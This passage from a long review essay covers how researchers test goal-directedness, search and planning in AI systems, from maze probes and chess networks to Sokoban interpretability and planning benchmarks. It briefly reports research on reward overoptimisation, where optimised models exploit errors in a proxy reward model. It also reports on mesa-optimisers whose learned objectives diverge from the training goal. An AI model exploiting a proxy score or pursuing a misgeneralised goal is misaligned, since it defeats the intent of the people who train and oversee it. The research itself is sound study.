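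The share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like ones. Mirroring, rotating or transposing the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a habit such as always heading for the bottom right, though a policy trained on mazes in every orientation would pass this test too.

A further test, similar to devaluation, used mazes in which the model had to collect a key to open a locked door. It collected the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it did so because it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.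 If so, GPT-OSS-20B pursued the stated goal but also had something like a habit of going for keys.

They also trained small networks, called *probes*, to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe identified about 70% of the maze's squares correctly. It usually placed the goal and the model's position near the right squares, but it was poor at locating walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the map the probe recovered, so many errors might have come from the model having an inaccurate map instead of lacking a purpose. However, on average 82.5% of all its moves were optimal on the recovered map, compared with 87% in the real maze, so the recovered map is at best a rough copy of the information the model used.

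Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from the model's activity. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activity from after the model had written its reasoning, compared with 42% using activity from before. It predicted five moves in a row more accurately from activity before the reasoning, but was still right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, although that is a weak baseline because routes through a maze often continue in one direction.

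These probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, at the part of the text describing the maze or just before the move. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

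### A classification based on available options

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose classifying AI systems by how much agency they have. Their three criteria are that a system's actions should be based on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its model of the world, and be explainable by tracing them to those internal states. An active inference agent meets all three by design, because it stores its beliefs and preferences as separate probability distributions that an observer can inspect.

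To measure the degree of agency, Wilson and colleagues use *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that a system's actions could carry about its next observation:

Empowerment = max_{p(a)} I(A; O)

In one example, a maze has cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. Going left or right traps the agent there for good, but it can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After visiting the cue, it has three distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once it is trapped, every action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is zero.

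Wilson and colleagues treat these values as levels of agency. They argue that physical restrictions are enough to govern a system with zero empowerment, but that a system with high empowerment must be governed through its preferences. The example gives this little support, because the same agent has all three levels at different moments, so the measure describes the agent's situation more than the kind of system it is. In the ring, anyone who knows the map has 3 bits of empowerment, even somebody who moves the counter at random.

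Wilson and colleagues also report that the result depends on which observations are counted. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as what it finds there, so every action has a different result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. If we count only the actions an agent would actually choose, an agent that always goes to the cue and then to the cheese has no empowerment, even though it steers reliably.

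### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, goal-directedness scores only measure how well a particular formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that behaviour can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whatever it does, every path is optimal. MEG is zero in both cases, but they reply that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This objection is weaker if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues treat it, because watching actions can't provide evidence when they all have the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that comparing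 a system's behaviour with its own abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with such cases.

It is harder to decide how precisely to state a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese only if it can eat it now. Experiments can rule out some of these. In the ring, if somebody closes room 3, a system that wanted any odd-numbered room will go to room 1, 5 or 7 instead. But there are always more precise versions of the goal, and no finite series of experiments can separate them all.

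Looking inside a system doesn't avoid this problem. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. It used networks trained with rare rewards as goal-directed examples and networks trained with frequent rewards as the contrast. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier depends on its examples and can't identify which of several similar goals a network has.

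Another example in the paper involves two mice that react to each other. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the simple causal models behind MEG no longer apply, and the alternative models quickly become too large to compute. This seriously limits MEG's practical use for AI systems that interact with people and with each other. The example shows that goal-directedness can be hard to calculate, but not that it depends on the observer.

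Some researchers accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer, and they build on this. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies when we can treat a system as if it were an agent. It counts thermostats among such systems, even if they lack something that real agents have. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether we can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents.

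Orseau and colleagues also call their definition relative, because observers can start from different assumptions. Evidence can still bring the observers' conclusions closer together, but only if they agree on which goals and devices to consider. For example, someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the planner being an agent will, after the eight trips to room 3, put the odds at 233 to 1 in favour.

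Experimental results don't depend on the observer in the same way. The observer chooses which changes to test and how to summarise the results, but doesn't determine whether a system still goes to room 3 after learning that room 6 is the new goal. The list of changes a system adapts to is often more useful than a single score for predicting what it will do.

### Passing without search and failing despite a goal

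A large enough table can pass all these tests in the ring without search. It needs only 64 × 2 × 9 = 1,152 entries to cover every start and goal, both directions of movement, and the loss of any one shift. Passing is therefore evidence of steering, but it is evidence of search only if training didn't cover the change.

With language models, it can also be unclear whose goal a test has detected. A base model could pass a devaluation test by simulating a goal-directed person, and fail it if the prompt described someone who acts out of habit. An experimenter could check this by changing only the description of the person. If the behaviour changes with the description, the goal belongs to the character and not to the model in general.

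A system may also fail a test even though it has a goal. GPT-OSS-20B made many more mistakes in complicated mazes, where the goal was the same but finding the route was harder. Other systems may not have noticed the change, or may be pursuing a goal the experimenter didn't consider. For example, a rat that keeps pressing the lever might like pressing it.

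## Novel problems and extra computing time

The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation leads to two testable predictions. A searcher should do better with more computing time per problem, and a learned mapping should do worse as problems become less like its training data.

Both predictions have exceptions. Long multiplication takes more steps for larger numbers but doesn't compare candidates, so a system can benefit from extra time without searching. A system that does search can still fail on unfamiliar problems if it judges candidates by a learned score.

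### Go and chess with the search switched off

Board games allow a clean comparison, because a programmer can switch off a program's search and let its network play alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and learned from the results of its own searches, as did its successor AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They used the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

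With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. In theory, this gap means odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although ratings so far apart depend on chains of matches between closer opponents. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

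Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting to train.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a network can learn in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without considering the opponent's replies.

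The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between chess programs. Where a program has two networks, it shows the stronger one.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Chess transformer | 2,299 | Not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | Not applicable | 2,711 |

The transformer achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

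The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised most of them. Spreading each target value over neighbouring values during training contributed to this result. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had found that this helped the transformer do better on puzzles.

A mapping can therefore reproduce much of a searcher's skill in new positions, so good play in an unfamiliar position is not by itself evidence that a system is searching. The transformer is still 412 rating points weaker than its teacher, which would be expected to score about 91% against it. Adding search raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero by more than 400 points each. Networks have continued to improve, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*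 (2026) describes a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were almost certain to win, it gave them all nearly the same value and could switch between plans without carrying any of them out. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the rating against people partly reflects Stockfish's choices.

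Search doesn't always prevent mistakes in unfamiliar positions. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a network with search. The opponent was not good at ordinary Go, but it won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly. KataGo's search relied on the network's evaluations, so it had the network's weaknesses too.

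### How a predictor can search

A language model can search over many passes because it reads what it has already written. It can write down a step, work out where that step leads, find a contradiction and try another. The model still relies on what it has learned to propose and judge these steps, so it may never propose the right one, or may propose it and then reject it.

A program can also generate many answers and select one. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a language model up to 250 attempts at each software repair in a set. The share of problems with at least one successful attempt rose from 15.9% to 56%, and automated tests could identify the successes. For problems without such tests, the results of choosing by majority vote or with a reward model stopped improving much after several hundred attempts.

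The selection step can limit what extra computing time achieves. Suppose one answer in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. Among a thousand answers, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones will pass, so only about 9% of the answers that pass are correct. Generating a million answers doesn't change this percentage.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a similar problem at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller, imperfect reward models on its scores. They then optimised language models' answers against an imperfect model, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder, the large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in that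 score roughly followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The KL divergence for the best of n is about log n − (n − 1)/n in natural-log units, or 2.05 for 20 answers and 5.91 for 1,000.

Reinforcement learning, the amortised method, moved much further from the starting model than the direct method did for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues cautioned against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. When they compared the methods by the imperfect model's score, the difference was smaller, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Both methods eventually exploited errors in the score.

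Later work found the same decline in other methods, as well as ways to reduce it. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues combined several reward models into a cautious estimate, which almost eliminated the decline for best-of-n selection. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n selection can get worse when n is too large, and proposed a selection method whose guarantees don't weaken as n grows.

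### Planning puzzles with disguised names

PlanBench, a set of planning problems from 2022, includes puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. Its *Mystery Blocksworld* version keeps the same problems but replaces their terms with unrelated words. A conventional planner works only from the rules, so the new words don't affect it, but a mapping learned from texts about blocks should do worse on the renamed problems.

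In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 a translation of the disguised names raised its score only to 10%.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the new names were made of random characters. On 110 larger ordinary problems, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the problems in the original and disguised sets in about a quarter of a second each.

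Some newer models do much better on disguised problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld and GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. GPT-5.4's low score may have more to do with its settings than its ability, because it averaged about 28% across four PlanBench tasks while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems for a conventional planner, the combined system solved every Mystery Blocksworld problem. Another language model graded these answers, which is less reliable than checking each plan with a simulator.

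Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new problems in eight domains, including some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with validation software. They then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings.

| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
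|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core, while the language models used far more computing power. The comparison therefore covers what the systems can solve, not how efficiently they solve it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle in four of the eight domains, even with random names. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in those domains, and from 141 to 134 in the other four, where it never recognised the puzzle. Recognising puzzles therefore doesn't explain why it did so well.

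Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems, which suggests it used extra computation to make up for the missing names. But longer reasoning doesn't always mean more search. For the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This procedure works for every such puzzle, so the model doesn't have to compare plans.

The names used in a problem still affect how well some models perform. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms in block puzzles while keeping the problems and their shortest solutions the same. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% when all of them were renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke the rules.

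### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that models trained to reason still failed to develop general methods for solving planning problems. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. With the same amount of computing, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately difficult ones. Both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left.

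Much of the dispute concerned the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that a simple rule determines each move, so a long solution doesn't need a difficult search. The models it tested usually wrote a correct program to print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks.

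Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the model didn't need to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve it without error in only 8% of attempts. The failures are therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to search.

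In the other puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left together. The Apple study included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. These cases are small but have very few valid routes, and the model wrote its longest reasoning for them.

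These small cases are more informative about search than the long ones. With a boat for four, the player can repeat a simple pattern for any number of pairs, but a boat for three requires finding one of the few valid sequences of moves.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests systems on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. The system has to find out what its actions do and then use them to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method based on how many actions a system takes:

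score for a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human benchmark is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1%. This limits the benefit of trying actions at random until something works.

The best score on the standard test set-up rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, when ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its results for OpenAI's newest model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model itself on games that are not fully public. It also tested the model with a different *harness*, the program that connects the model to the game.

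The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories so that earlier work remains available. The best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
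| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model scored much higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the low one, as one would expect if it used the reasoning to compare possible actions. The total cost also fell, from about $38,000 to $26,000. But the model scored better with reasoning off than at the low setting, so more reasoning did not always help. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made little difference. Retaining earlier work mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each action.

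OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The standard harness discarded private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a different set of games from the ones ARC Prize used for Astra.

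Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. TNW had made the same comparison, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected it because the two results came from different harnesses. The standard harness is better for measuring progress between models. The Provider Adapter result is still relevant to agency, because a system that steers over many steps needs to retain what it has learned.

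With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people. With the standard harness, Astra's notes compactly described the rules, the positions of objects and its planned sequence of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra also wrote its own search programs, including one for solving mazes.

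These results are good evidence that Astra can learn how a new environment works and plan in it, but they don't show how different the games were from its training data. OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games, even if none had exactly the same rules. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike many real tasks.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem is a stricter test of novelty, because nobody has written down the answer. If a language model solves one, that could refute the claim that a predictor can't exceed its data, depending on whether the claim is about the base model alone, the model after training on outcomes, or a larger program that searches through the model's answers.

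One early success used a language model as part of a larger program called FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023. The model writes many candidate programs. An evaluator runs and scores each one, and FunSearch shows some of the best to the model as starting points for new attempts. The researchers did not train the model further on the problems. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, when the largest known set had 496. Anyone can check the set with a computer.

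OpenAI stated in its July 2026 post that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a network of points joined by edges. The conjecture is that if removing any single edge never disconnects part of a graph, the graph has a collection of cycles that together cover every edge exactly twice. In the post, OpenAI mentions the result in passing and reports no independent check of it.

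Even a confirmed proof would not show that a base model could have produced it in a single attempt, because OpenAI trains its models to reason before answering. A proof that a base model writes only very rarely can still appear among many attempts, and training on the successful attempts can make it more common. In both cases, checking which attempts succeed adds information that the original text didn't contain.

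In mathematics, this checker can be a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the proof is written in ordinary prose, other mathematicians have to check the reasoning.

A predictor can sometimes do better than the people whose records it learned from, even without a search or a checker. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated up to 1,000. It played at a rating of about 1,500 when it almost always chose its most probable move. Different players make different mistakes, so the best move can be the most common choice even if each player often misses it. If every player found the best move 40% of the time and otherwise made one of six equally common mistakes, each mistake would occur only 10% of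 the time, and always choosing the most common move would find the best one every time.

Systems built on predictors can therefore exceed their data. This doesn't affect the narrower argument about a textbook from 2100, because that argument concerns only what a perfect predictor would write.

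## Looking for planning inside neural networks

Behaviour often doesn't show whether a system compares plans or applies a learned mapping, so some researchers have looked for planning in the internal activity of neural networks.

### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. This is direct optimisation with the added condition that the system itself contains the objective. A training algorithm is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it produces is an optimiser too, the training algorithm is called the *base optimiser* and the network a *mesa-optimiser*.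 *Mesa-optimiser* refers to the whole network, not to a second agent within it.

The objective that such a network searches by, its *mesa-objective*, can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for doors and searching for red things would earn the same reward in training. In new mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, a network that had learned to search for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

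By this definition, behaviour alone can't make something an optimiser. The program that subtracts room numbers in the ring steers perfectly, but it isn't an optimiser because it compares nothing. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent goals, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, prefer a behavioural definition. They ask whether we should deny that a network plans if it has learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. The behavioural definition may be enough to predict what a system will do in familiar conditions, but an internal definition matters more for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

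### What would count as evidence

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a search generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could therefore have a plan without having searched for it. The table lists possible findings from weakest to strongest.

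| Finding | How researchers test for it | What could explain it without search |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read future actions or states from the network's activity | Train a simple probe on the activity | The future follows predictably from the present, and the network doesn't use the information |
| Changing that information changes the action to match | Edit the activity and watch what the network does | The network represents one course of action, which it got from a learned mapping |
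| The network repeatedly compares candidates and selects one | Trace several candidates over time, then disable the comparison | Very little, although it may still be unclear what objective the network uses |

For example, a network for the ring might first look up its destination, room 3, and then look up the shift that leads there. A probe could read the destination, and changing it to room 6 would send the counter to room 6. The network would still have computed only one destination and one move.

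Even the weakest finding, that a probe can predict future moves from a network's activations, needs a baseline. A complicated probe might compute those moves itself from the current position, so researchers use simple probes and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the information it holds at a particular square.

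The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should already hold important information at h4, the destination of the third move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added. They then copied the activity at one square in one layer from the altered run into the original. If the network then gives the winning move a lower probability, its choice depended on information in the activity they replaced. They chose alterations that strongly affected this network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's, so simple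 rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the results.

They measured confidence by the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves, had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

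Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the strength of this connection to zero, which changes one number among about 1.5 million. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Removing all the head's other 4,095 connections at once had a much smaller effect.

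Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, including 22 that follow knight moves. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from reading the square of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. This suggests that the network computes what the piece could do after reaching that square. A probe also identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

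This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. The puzzles were also unusual in that the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

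*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. The amount of look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, a network might represent the right continuation internally and still play a different move.

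This result is relevant to predictors because the network's developers trained it to match the output of searches by an earlier version of Leela. The network therefore predicts a searcher's choices, and it looks ahead to do so. Yudkowsky's argument about predicting human text left open whether predicting a planner would require any planning. In this case, training on a planner's choices did produce some of the planner's computation.

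### Learning to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning algorithm or a model of the game. Their best-known design has three layers, which run three times before each move. The network carries its internal activity over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier computation.

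After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Networks of this type also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made them wait for up to ten steps before their first move. A simpler network with a memory did not improve with the extra time.

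Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, they trained probes to predict how the player would next enter it and which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of intended routes. Probes trained on the network's activity were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw board, and the map became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move. During training, this information appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

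Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally used the short route. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the route to take. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random activity of a similar size instead.

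| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits show that the plans influence behaviour. The study's evidence for search was less direct. The maps seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes switched to another route when the first was blocked, but this was the researchers' interpretation of examples.

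Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on difficult standard levels. A probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's activity to change a box's direction worked in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted the best of the alternative directions. A probe for the player's own direction also predicted well, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time, so information can be easy to read from a network without driving its behaviour.

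The researchers also found that the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the plan improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. When the researchers trained new networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training had apparently favoured circling because it gives the network more computation before an irreversible push.

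At that point, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They couldn't find a value for each competing plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

### A search process in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, gave a more detailed answer in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 of the network's *channels*, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high number at a square means that the player or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

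The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its connections extend these pieces square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The connections encode where each move leads, so they contain part of a model of the game.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another path take over.
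4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections behind this competition, both routes stayed active. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a network learned to compare routes and select one. It could also explain the mismatch with A*, which examines positions one at a time. A process that extends many paths at once would not necessarily take longer when A* has more positions to examine.

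Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and they find a small difference between its internal values and its training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the network's numbers along a path don't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because shorter paths tend to connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two paths.

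Whether this meets the strict definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective. The network has candidates, a way to reject them and values that favour paths leading to targets. But the competition is between directions at individual squares, and the researchers found no component that scores complete plans. It is fairer to say that training produced a search-like planning process than a general planner with a stated goal. The main analysis covers one small network, although the researchers found the same main components in four others.

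### Preparing for later words

Language models also hold information about words they have yet to write. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that helps only with later tokens. In *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

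Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with *myopic training*, in which the loss at later positions can't adjust the computations at earlier ones. If models depend on pre-caching, myopic training should make them perform worse.

The first experiment used a task that made pre-caching useful. The model received a series of numbers, and at each position it usually had to output the current one. With probability p, it instead had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. The easiest approach is to compute the function for each number when it arrives and store the result. With p = 0.01, each result had a 90% chance of never being used, but the ordinary model still learned to store them. Its loss on a standard scale was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

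On natural language, by contrast, a small model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use information from earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier positions without being trained to prepare for later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

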